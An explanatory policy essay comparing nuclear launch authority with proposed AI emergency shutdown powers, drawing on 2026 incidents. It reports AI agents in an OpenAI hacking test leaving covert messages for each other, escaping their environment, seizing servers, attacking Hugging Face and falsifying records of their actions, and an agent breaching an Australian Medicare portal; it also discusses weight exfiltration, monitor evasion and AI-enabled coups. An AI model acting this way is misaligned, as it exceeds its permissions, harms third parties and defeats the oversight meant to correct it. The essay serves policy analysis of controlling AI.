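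On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline would let the government block models deemed unsafe and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make companies suspend work on advanced AI until regulators in a new federal department had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. It would also ban superintelligence permanently. The sponsors' summary, which WLRN quotes, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or is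 capable enough to dominate humans. Violators could face decades in prison.

This bill would suspend development without an emergency finding by any official, because Congress would in effect have made that finding in the statute. Officials would instead decide when work could resume. If they were slow or could not agree, development would stay suspended, whereas under the other federal proposals it would continue. Someone would still have to decide whether a particular model counted as superintelligence, and the definition leaves a lot of room for argument. The bill has not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January.

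### California's plan

California may act before Congress does. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a state agency that had consulted four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes giving "the state" authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Its list of recommendations does not assign that decision to a particular official.

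California officials could act if they had strong evidence that a catastrophe was imminent, or that people were at serious risk of losing control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Their order would take effect immediately, and the company could then ask a court to suspend it. The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after each order and update its safety guidance. The Kill Switch Act does not require officials to lift an order when the danger passes, or to investigate it and update guidance afterward.

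The developer would get the first chance to act. The state could step in only when the developer "cannot or will not contain" the system, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. This protects companies against a hasty official, but it could delay the state's response. If a company insisted that it had the problem under control, someone in the state government would have to decide when to stop believing it and step in.

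The state would also learn of problems sooner. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. For an imminent catastrophic risk, the limit would be 24 hours, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Companies would have to arrange shutdown procedures with their cloud providers and let independent experts test them. Changing who gives the order would not solve the difficulty of disabling models already running on independent outside servers, which the state's report acknowledges, according to Al Bayan.

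A proposed ballot initiative would give the power to a commission. According to the summary on the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives* page, the commission would issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm and could delay an expansion of an AI system's capabilities in limited circumstances.

None of the recommendations is law. Newsom wanted lawmakers to pass them before he leaves office and raised the possibility of a special session. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli thought this unlikely, because lawmakers will meet for only an hour or two on December 7 and then recess until January 4. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, says that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office on January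 4 and has promised to follow through. Wiblin thinks companies are more likely to challenge the plan in court than Congress is to override it.

### Who decides under each proposal

A dash in this table marks a point that the summaries and news reports discussed above leave open.

| Proposal | Who makes the finding | Who must agree | Trigger | Speed | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
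| National emergency (existing law) | President | Nobody | President's judgment | Immediate | One year, renewable | Courts, or Congress subject to a veto |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | Nobody, but the secretary must consult two officials | A covered incident has occurred outside testing | No deadline for the order; company has 15 days to report | No end date | Secretary replies to a petition within five days; appeals court |
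| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | — | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | — | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act outline | — | — | "Serious and immediate danger" | — | — | Due process, details to come |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Federal judge | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Evaluators have 72 hours to report, then a court application | — | Judge rules before the model stops |
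| California's recommendations | State officials | No court beforehand | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of loss of control, and the company cannot or will not act | Immediate | Until the imminent danger passes | Courts, while the order stands |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in the statute | — | Work on advanced AI | No separate finding | Until safety requirements exist; permanent for superintelligence | — |

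### Which designs resemble sole authority?

The Kill Switch Act resembles sole launch authority most closely. One person decides whether the conditions for an order exist, chooses the order, and rules on the company's first appeal. The required consultation is no stronger than the conference a president holds before a nuclear launch. The important difference is that a court can review a shutdown order in time to reverse it. If a judge overturns the order after two weeks, the company can restart its model, though its customers may have suffered in the meantime.

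The FRONTIER Act seems to follow the same pattern, with the commerce secretary in charge, but how closely it resembles sole authority depends on what review it allows. California's plan also lets officials act before a judge reviews the evidence. It restricts them more than the Kill Switch Act restricts the secretary, because the company gets the first chance to act and the order must end when the danger does. Anthropic's draft does not resemble sole authority over shutdowns, because the department that makes the finding cannot give the order, but it does give one department sole control over whether to ask for a shutdown.

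Both cabinet secretaries also answer to the president, who can fire them. A president who wanted a rival's company shut down could press the homeland security secretary to find a covered incident, and replace a secretary who refused. A president could also block a shutdown. In September, Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If he held to that view during a real emergency, he could tell the secretary to make no finding, and under the Kill Switch Act nobody else could make one. Anthropic's draft has the same weakness, because the judge can't act until the Commerce Department asks.

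Congress would probably need Trump's signature to change any of this before his term ends. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. To pass without his signature, a bill that lets someone other than the president's appointees order a shutdown would therefore need the votes of dozens of Republicans in the House and at least eleven in the Senate.

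## Does an AI emergency finding have to be made in minutes?

An AI emergency finding probably doesn't have to be made in minutes, judging by the emergencies so far. In two 2026 incidents with good public timelines, most of the delay came before any official could have decided anything, because nobody had noticed what the AI agents were doing or worked out who ran them. Some AI emergencies could still do serious damage within minutes, but the response they need that quickly is to switch something off, which a developer or an automatic rule can do without an official finding.

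### Five intervals

In an emergency, someone has to detect that something is wrong, attribute it to a particular country or system, decide what to do, carry out the decision, and reverse the response if the finding was mistaken or the danger passes. Giving the decision to one person shortens only the third step, which helps little if the first two take much longer.

In a missile attack, the decision takes up much of the available time, roughly eight to thirteen minutes on Blair's timeline, so deciding faster makes a real difference.

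### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, when agents running on those models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers the attack but not OpenAI's response in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), so the timeline of that response relies on OpenAI's own account.

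The trouble began two months earlier, in May, when agents in training found an unauthorized way to leave messages for each other. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent doing this and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a hacking test. Responders investigated, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test. On July 5, after a server failed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. The staff took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed hacking tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again on July 8.

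METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on Saturday, July 11. The agents gained administrator access to several groups of the company's servers within 13 hours of first running commands on one of its machines. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and METR does not know why. The last action came on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team cut network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's own report by the consultancy noze.

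Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16, when the company did not know which model was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 19, which at first seemed unrelated. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords that OpenAI's agents had collected. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attackers had used them.

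OpenAI stopped the tests that day. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of experimental models involved, but they later found another version and shut it down on July 29.

### The Medicare portal

A month before that attack, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It took non-public statistics and internal files but, as far as OpenAI and the government can tell, no personal records.

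Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from emails and texts the government released in November. The breach took place early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by August 12, after searching its old logs. It did not tell Australia until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, read the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, rated the incident "low" in impact, and took the portal offline at six that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on September 19.

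In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

| Interval | Missile attack | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
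| Detecting | Seconds | About two days for Hugging Face, eight for OpenAI | 54 days for OpenAI |
| Attributing | Minutes | About a week after Hugging Face noticed | Immediate for OpenAI, but Australia heard a month later |
| Deciding | 8 to 13 minutes | Hours | Five and a half days from the email |
| Carrying out | Minutes | Same day for the tests, three to nine days for the models | Same day |
| Reversing | Impossible | OpenAI can restart the models | Australia can put the portal back online |

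### Would a faster official decision have helped?

During the attack on Hugging Face, an official could have declared an emergency within minutes but would not have known which system to shut down. To be sure of stopping the right one, the official would have had to shut down every advanced model in the country. That might have disabled the defenders too, because Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days.

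By the time OpenAI made the connection on July 20, the attack had been over for a week. OpenAI stopped the tests first and the models later, so a government order might have shut down the models before July 23. That would have saved a few days in carrying out the decision, whether the official took ten minutes or ten hours to make it.

A decision to stop would have been most useful in late June or early July. Someone who took a week to consider the June 27 alert would still have finished before the attack. But nobody in government knew about the alert, and a hacking test that produces suspicious activity is not obviously an emergency. Stopping that one test might not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs. Suspending all hacking tests after July 5, until staff understood how the agents were communicating, would probably have prevented the attack.

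Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI was judging its own system against an attack it already understood. If it is right, better detection would have saved more time than any change in who makes the decision.

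In the Medicare case, the portal was closed 88 days after the breach, and the government had OpenAI's email for fewer than six of those days. A minister who acted the moment the email arrived could have saved at most that time. There was also no attack left to stop, since OpenAI's review found no sign of continuing access.

Australia's response has focused on the earlier intervals. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that in November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting of AI breaches within a fixed time. The government has not yet said what the limit will be. Detection may already be improving. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports Kwon's testimony that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which let it warn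 the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

### The case for minutes

These two incidents may be a poor guide to worse ones. Neither caused lasting, large-scale damage, and the attack on Hugging Face ended partly because the agents' runs ended. An agent with more time, or one whose goal required destroying something, could have done much more harm before anyone attributed the attack.

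Parts of the Hugging Face attack were also very fast. On July 11, agents posted the company's internal passwords to their shared message board 26 minutes after first extracting them, which left less than half an hour to keep the passwords from spreading to hundreds of other agents. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports an Australian government advisory on how advanced AI is shortening attacks from days to hours. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the time between the discovery of a security flaw and its use in an attack had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. His figure measures how long defenders have to fix a flaw, not how long they have once an attack begins. Most of this evidence points to hours, though individual steps can take minutes.

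The risk that a model will copy its own weights to an outside machine is a stronger reason for haste. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers but may never be able to shut down a copy elsewhere. Like a missile launch, the copying would be irreversible, and it could happen quickly. A model made up of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, would take up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 13 minutes. Nobody is known to have caught a model doing this outside a test, so the danger remains conjecture. Developers can slow such a transfer by limiting in advance how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, it would take more than nine days.

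The closest precedent for an AI attack on power grids, hospitals or water systems is the December 2015 attack in Ukraine, when human hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers. The hackers had been inside the networks of three electricity companies for months before they hit all three within about half an hour. Workers restored the power within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. An AI system might need only hours inside the networks instead of months, although no AI system is publicly known to have carried out such an attack on its own.

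Even if an attack on a power grid had to be stopped within minutes, the grid's operator would probably act first. *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, tells boards to accept that urgent fixes will sometimes briefly take online services down. A utility that has accepted this in advance can disconnect a system under attack without knowing whether the attacker is an AI, and without anyone in government declaring an emergency.

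### The case for days or weeks

Other AI emergencies would develop slowly. A training run might produce a model with dangerous abilities or a tendency to evade its controls, but training an advanced model usually takes weeks or months, and the danger often shows up gradually. The experimental model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face began training on June 11, according to Willison's timeline, and the attack came a month later. An official who suspected a problem in mid-June could have spent a few days checking with little added risk.

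Taking those days would also improve the finding. Three METR and Redwood Research investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analyzed records from about 1,300 agents, but could not explain everything they saw. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. An official who had to decide in ten minutes would have almost none of this evidence and would depend on the developer's account.

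The same is true of rising capabilities. If new models are steadily getting better at designing biological weapons, for example, next week's danger is likely to be close to today's. One exception is a planned release, particularly of a model's weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. But the developer chooses the release date, so a law could require enough notice for officials to object.

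Accelerating AI research is the hardest of these to judge. AI systems already help build their successors, and some researchers fear that progress could become too fast for governments to keep up. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's outline assumes a danger that grows over months. If AI made research ten times faster, three months of progress would take about nine days, which would be alarming but would still leave days for a finding. A jump from manageable to uncontrollable within an hour is possible in theory, but there is no evidence so far of anything close to it.

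More time does not guarantee a decision. OpenAI's staff had two weeks between the June alert and the attack, and they used part of that time to get their tests running again. Without a deadline, people can keep waiting for better evidence until it is too late. A law could address this by requiring officials to make a finding within a few days or explain in writing why they had not.

### Stopping without a finding

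In July, the people running the systems intervened first. Hugging Face's staff cut off the attackers, and OpenAI's staff stopped the tests. Neither needed an emergency finding, because a company can turn off its own computers without the government's permission.

A company can also decide in advance when it will stop. Since the attack, OpenAI has aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors flag worrying behavior in a model. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds. Doubt about a missile warning is a reason to hold fire, but it makes sense to pause a test when in doubt because the test can start again the next day. The rule resembles predelegation, except that it lets subordinates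 stop an activity rather than launch an attack.

Stock exchanges have used preset rules of this kind for decades. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. The current version compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, with its closing level on the previous day:

- A fall of 7 percent halts trading for 15 minutes.
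- A fall of 13 percent halts it for another 15 minutes.
- A fall of 20 percent halts it for the rest of the day.

The first two rules do not apply from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes. The exchanges and their regulator decided which falls count as emergencies when they wrote the rules, so nobody has to decide on the day. The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

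Some automatic halts happen much faster than any official could act. On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes in the "flash crash". A futures exchange's software paused trading in the main stock-index contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

A market halt is useful if it gives people time to find out what is happening, even if it is the wrong response to the underlying problem. An AI law could work the same way by requiring developers to pause a system automatically if, for instance, it reaches the internet from a test that is supposed to be isolated. The pause might last two or three days, and officials could take that time to decide whether to extend it because the system would already be off.

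This would work best for tests and training runs, where a false alarm mostly just delays the developer. It is riskier for a product that hospitals and businesses use all day. A sensible rule for such a product might automatically suspend one account, or cut the model's access to certain tools, and let a person decide whether to shut it down completely.

### Where preset rules fail

A preset rule can only respond to what its writers thought to measure. Exchanges can watch a price index, but no single number shows whether an AI system is dangerous. Even with a good number, the threshold can be wrong. The Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent in the flash crash, too little to trip the market-wide rules of the time. At OpenAI, staff blocked the route agents had been using to communicate, and within days the agents found another.

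People also change their behavior when they know where the threshold is. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days, because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before trading halted. AI agents may also try to deceive the monitor. METR found that the agents in July had researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and that about 7 percent of the records it evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsification. A rule that relies on those records could fail when the developer needs it.

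A developer's rules also cannot stop a copy of a model that the developer does not control. When commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack, the company used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. That was a good use, but an attacker could run a copy just as easily, and the model's developer could not switch off either one. A quick finding would not solve this, because the government would first have to locate the machines.

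The best argument for giving the government its own power is that a developer may be unwilling to pause. A circuit breaker works because the exchange enforces it and no trader can opt out. An AI company writes rules for itself, so the people who would lose money or time from a pause also choose the threshold and read the alerts. OpenAI's staff decided for themselves in June that the test could continue, though there is no sign that they acted in bad faith. A company in a close race with a rival might decide to continue despite much stronger evidence of danger.

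If a company like that refused to stop a system that was causing more damage by the minute, an official would need to act very quickly. Nothing like this has happened yet. A fast order would work only if the official could reach the data center's operators at any hour, and the operators had a legal duty to obey and a shutdown procedure they had already tested. Setting that up could take months, so it would have to be in place before the emergency.

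## Which dangers of a lone decision-maker carry over to AI?

All four nuclear dangers carry over to AI emergencies, but some become less serious and others more so. An impaired official matters less, because a bad shutdown order does far less harm than a bad launch. A false alarm also does less harm, though it may be harder to recognize, even afterwards. Dependence on briefers gets worse, because the best evidence usually belongs to the company under suspicion. Informal checks would probably work better against a bad order, but they cannot make an unwilling official act. That unwillingness and the use of emergency powers to favor or punish a company may both matter more for AI than any of the four, though they rarely come up in the nuclear debate.

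### Who has made the comparison

Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison between sole launch authority and the power to declare an AI emergency. The closest work is *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), written for the research organization Forethought. Torges worries that a military of autonomous weapons would obey whoever controlled it, because it would have no soldiers to hesitate or refuse. He borrows three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command: checking that orders are genuine, limiting how much of the force any one part of the network can reach, and either requiring more than one party to agree or letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds.

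Torges's safeguards would also suit a power to shut down AI models. A hacker who could forge a secretary's order might switch off a model that hospitals use, so companies would need a way to authenticate orders. Torges expects leaders to welcome protection against hackers, because it keeps them in control, but to resist any rule that requires someone else's agreement.

Most other writing on nuclear weapons and AI addresses different questions. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, is about whether AI should have any part in nuclear warning and launch decisions. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) do discuss who should hold the power to shut down AI, and criticize lawmakers for leaving this "dangerously unclear", but they start from recent AI incidents. The comparison below therefore combines separate literatures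 on nuclear command and AI emergencies.

### An impaired or impulsive official

A drunk or furious president could start a nuclear war within minutes. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a drunk or furious homeland security secretary could order a company to shut down its model. The company might lose a lot of money before anyone corrected the mistake, but the secretary's staff, the president and the company's lawyers would all have time to try to reverse the order. An absent official is also less of a problem than in a nuclear crisis, because few AI emergencies are likely to get much worse in the time it takes to find a deputy.

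Lasting anger is more dangerous here than sudden rage, because delay does not remove it. An official with a grudge against a company may still want to shut it down after a month's reflection.

### False alarms that nobody can confirm

The closest thing to a real AI emergency order came on Friday, June 12, 2026. At 5:21 p.m., according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone.

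The dispute was over a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the supposed attackers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, was more cautious in *The Anthropic episode*, allowing that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern or might be an overreaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time that the government had not published the order. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* concluded that outsiders could hardly know who was right.

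A false missile warning is soon recognized as false because no missiles land. But shutting down an AI system can destroy the evidence that the shutdown was unnecessary. If nothing bad happens afterwards, the official can credit the order and the company can say there was never any danger. In September, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, Trump claimed that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which seems hard to test.

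Ambiguous warnings are also common. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN within days of each other. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said investigators had found no cyberattack or coordinated operation by another country (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). An official who assumed the worst in the first few hours might have shut down a model that had nothing to do with the outages.

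A mistaken shutdown would do much less harm than a mistaken launch, so it makes sense to order a shutdown on weaker evidence. Suppose an unnecessary shutdown would do one-hundredth as much harm as a disaster, and a shutdown would reliably prevent the disaster. Ordering one is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above about 1 percent. But most orders given on such weak evidence would turn out to be unnecessary, and after a few of them the public might stop believing the official.

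### Evidence from the company under suspicion

A president gets missile warnings from the government's own sensors, but an official investigating an AI system would depend heavily on the developer's records and on its staff to explain them. The developer has a reason to play down the danger, and a competitor has one to exaggerate it. R Street worries that the government could shut down a lab over any reported vulnerability, "regardless of who makes the claim".

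Officials may get better sources of information. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, which would help if the evaluators could report directly to the government. The Stop Rogue AI Act, another bill before Congress, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents and verifying who built them. Those guidelines might let officials identify an agent without waiting for its developer to come forward.

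The briefer could also be an AI system. July's attack on Hugging Face left far more records than a few officials could read in a day, so a government would probably use AI to sort through them. Alan Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warns in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the president's own AI systems might soon go further, "determining what counts as an emergency". He borrows the phrase "double black box" from Ashley Deeks, of the University of Virginia, to describe AI that nobody can fully explain, used inside a program that secrecy rules hide from outsiders.

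Rozenshtein describes a hypothetical attack. At 3:47 a.m., a foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the East Coast's electrical grid. Thirty milliseconds later, an American military AI estimates a 99.7 percent chance that the probe is preparation for an attack. In less than a second, it chooses a counterattack that its preset rules allow. Within three minutes of the probe, it has disrupted the other country's air defenses and power grids. An officer learns of this at 3:51, and the president hears about it at breakfast.

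This is fiction, and it concerns a counterattack rather than a shutdown. It shows how the nuclear menu problem could get worse, because here the president never sees any options. But AI could also improve briefings. Two systems from different companies could check each other's conclusions, much as radars check satellites, though systems trained on similar data might miss the same things.

### Informal checks

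Unlike a launch order, an AI emergency order would go to a private company whose engineers understand the system and whose lawyers have good reason to object. Before the June order, officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release of its new models, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The company complied when the formal order came, but announced the order the same day. So a bad shutdown order would probably meet more resistance, and meet it sooner, than a bad launch order would.

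Informal checks inside the government may be weaker for AI than for nuclear launch. The military has prepared for nuclear war for decades, and no department has comparable experience with AI emergencies. Rozenshtein points out that civil servants have always been able to delay or quietly resist what a president wants, and he fears that AI will end this by letting the White House monitor them. His example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which in 2025 used a Meta model to classify federal workers' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. This shows that the government can read replies in bulk, but not that it has used AI to find dissenters. Even so, officials who suspect that it has may be slower to object.

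None of these people can do much if the official in charge does nothing. A worried civil servant could ask the company to stop, but the company could refuse, as Anthropic apparently did before the June order.

### Refusing to act

Critics of sole launch authority mostly want to make it harder for a president to act, because wrongly holding fire is usually less dangerous than wrongly launching. In an AI emergency, failing to act may be the more dangerous mistake. If only one official can find that an emergency exists, and that official wrongly thinks the danger is imaginary, a real emergency will go unrecognized and the official may never have to explain why.

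An official who takes a warning as a personal attack is likely to distrust the next one, however good the evidence. Trump's statements make this more than a theoretical worry. In the September posts that called an AI takeover a hoax, he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and called the warnings a "sick conspiracy". According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Trump put the warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and saw the safety campaign as an attempt to deny him his place in history.

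His record is less consistent than those posts suggest. Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a 'kill switch' for AI* (2026) reports that in April he told Fox Business there "should be" a government kill switch. In June his administration forced two models offline. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reports that even on the day of the hoax posts, he told a technology conference that "we have to be a little bit careful", though without stopping an industry. He seems willing to act against a particular company, but much less willing to believe that people could lose control of an AI system. If he alone could make a finding, the country's protection against loss of control would depend on which of these views he held at the time.

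Trump also has a financial interest. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that his 2026 disclosures show purchases of millions of dollars of shares in Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Alphabet and other companies investing in AI. There is no evidence that these purchases changed his views, but an emergency order against one of these companies could cost him money.

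The problem is giving one skeptical official the power to block everyone else, even though the skeptic may be right. Giella reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, would rather require monitoring than a kill switch, and says AI systems have not reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". The part about grabbing computers looks doubtful after July, when OpenAI's agents took control of servers, but people did manage to shut them down.

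An official may also refuse to shut down an AI system for the same reasons a company might. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall reports that Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, says even a company with an easy way to shut down its system would have little incentive to use it, because doing so would hurt its competitive position and its operations. An official who fears losing a race with China, or being blamed for an unnecessary shutdown, would be reluctant too.

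The nuclear reforms are designed to stop an order, so they offer no remedy when a lone decision-maker fails to act. Another government with its own power to act would help more. Under California's plan, the state could act even if the federal government thought the danger was a hoax, unless Congress overrode state law.

### Favoring one company and punishing another

An emergency AI order could help one American company beat another, which a nuclear launch cannot do. The June letter required a license for two named Anthropic models, according to the Harvard Law Review.

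Anthropic already had a bad relationship with the administration. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, told Persuasion that the company's 2024 Pentagon contract restricted the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access, and Anthropic refused. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. The government then labeled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. A critic quoted in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* wrote that this label is meant only for firms that foreign adversaries control, such as Huawei.

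The government may have had a real security concern when it issued the June order, and it later lifted the order, so this history does not show that the order was a punishment. But the episode shows how hard it is to tell a precaution from a punishment when one department acts on unpublished evidence. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticizes officials for using "the fastest and least answerable instrument" they had, ten days after the White House chose voluntary vetting.

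An official could also abuse the power without using it. A company that knows the secretary can shut down its main product overnight may agree to demands that have nothing to do with safety, and the public might never hear about them. Favoritism would be even harder to detect, because the secretary could favor a friendly company by making no finding against it.

### When the emergency doesn't end

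Rozenshtein's lecture describes a broader danger, in which AI concentrates power in the presidency. He lists five ways this could happen:

- AI-related crises justify emergency powers.
- Automated surveillance lets the government enforce every law against everyone.
- Government messages drown out other voices.
- Secret military systems act too quickly for Congress or the courts to oversee.
- AI trained on the president's preferences applies them to decisions throughout the executive branch.

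Rozenshtein's argument about emergencies is the most relevant. Courts have usually deferred to presidents during emergencies, and he thinks the real limit on presidents was that emergencies were rare and temporary. AI could remove that limit by giving foreign enemies a constant means of attack. He imagines an attack on the power grid or banks. Within hours, the president invokes several emergency laws and orders AI surveillance of all network traffic. The surveillance continues even though the crisis ends within 48 hours.

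Most of this concerns a government that uses more AI in an emergency, whereas a shutdown order reduces its use. But if the law attached broad powers to a finding of emergency, the same finding could lead to both a shutdown and greater use of AI. A statute that lets an official stop a particular system is much safer in this respect than a general declaration of national emergency.

Courts may also be less passive than Rozenshtein fears. One of his examples is Trump's use of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorize tariffs, but by then Trump had been imposing them under it for about a year. Rozenshtein suggests ending emergency declarations after 30 or 60 days unless someone renews them, and admits that a president could veto such a law. Such a time limit would fill a gap in the Kill Switch Act,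 which sets no end date for a shutdown.

### AI-enabled coups

The most extreme danger is that one person could use AI to take over a country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that people trying to seize power have so far needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this check. The paper identifies three routes to a coup. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that look neutral, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

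An official could use an emergency order to help give a few government offices exclusive access to the strongest models, by citing a real or invented danger to suspend public use while those offices kept using them. The Kill Switch Act's requirement that orders be proportionate might prevent this if a court enforced it in time. The same power could also stop a coup by a company executive or a general who relied on a developer's model, unless the official was part of the plot.

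One objection is that exclusive access would be hard to achieve while several companies sell strong models. An official would have to suspend nearly all of those models, and people could still use foreign ones or copies they had already downloaded. A coup through emergency orders is therefore unlikely for now, but it would become easier if one company or government project built far stronger models than the others.

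Readers of the paper have also debated whether a human coup would make a takeover by AI less likely. One reader granted on the forum LessWrong that if AI systems seized a country and handed it to the person who had asked them to, this would be some evidence that they do what people want. But the reader thought a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotter would have to trust them and could not easily use humans to control them. If so, giving one person control of powerful AI is a poor safeguard against losing control of it.

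### How a shutdown differs from a launch

The worry that a second person's veto would weaken deterrence barely applies to shutting down a malfunctioning AI system, because no threat of retaliation is holding the system back. It might apply a little to companies, which may take fewer risks if they expect a firm response, but a company planning a product months ahead is unlikely to care whether a shutdown order would take an hour or a day.

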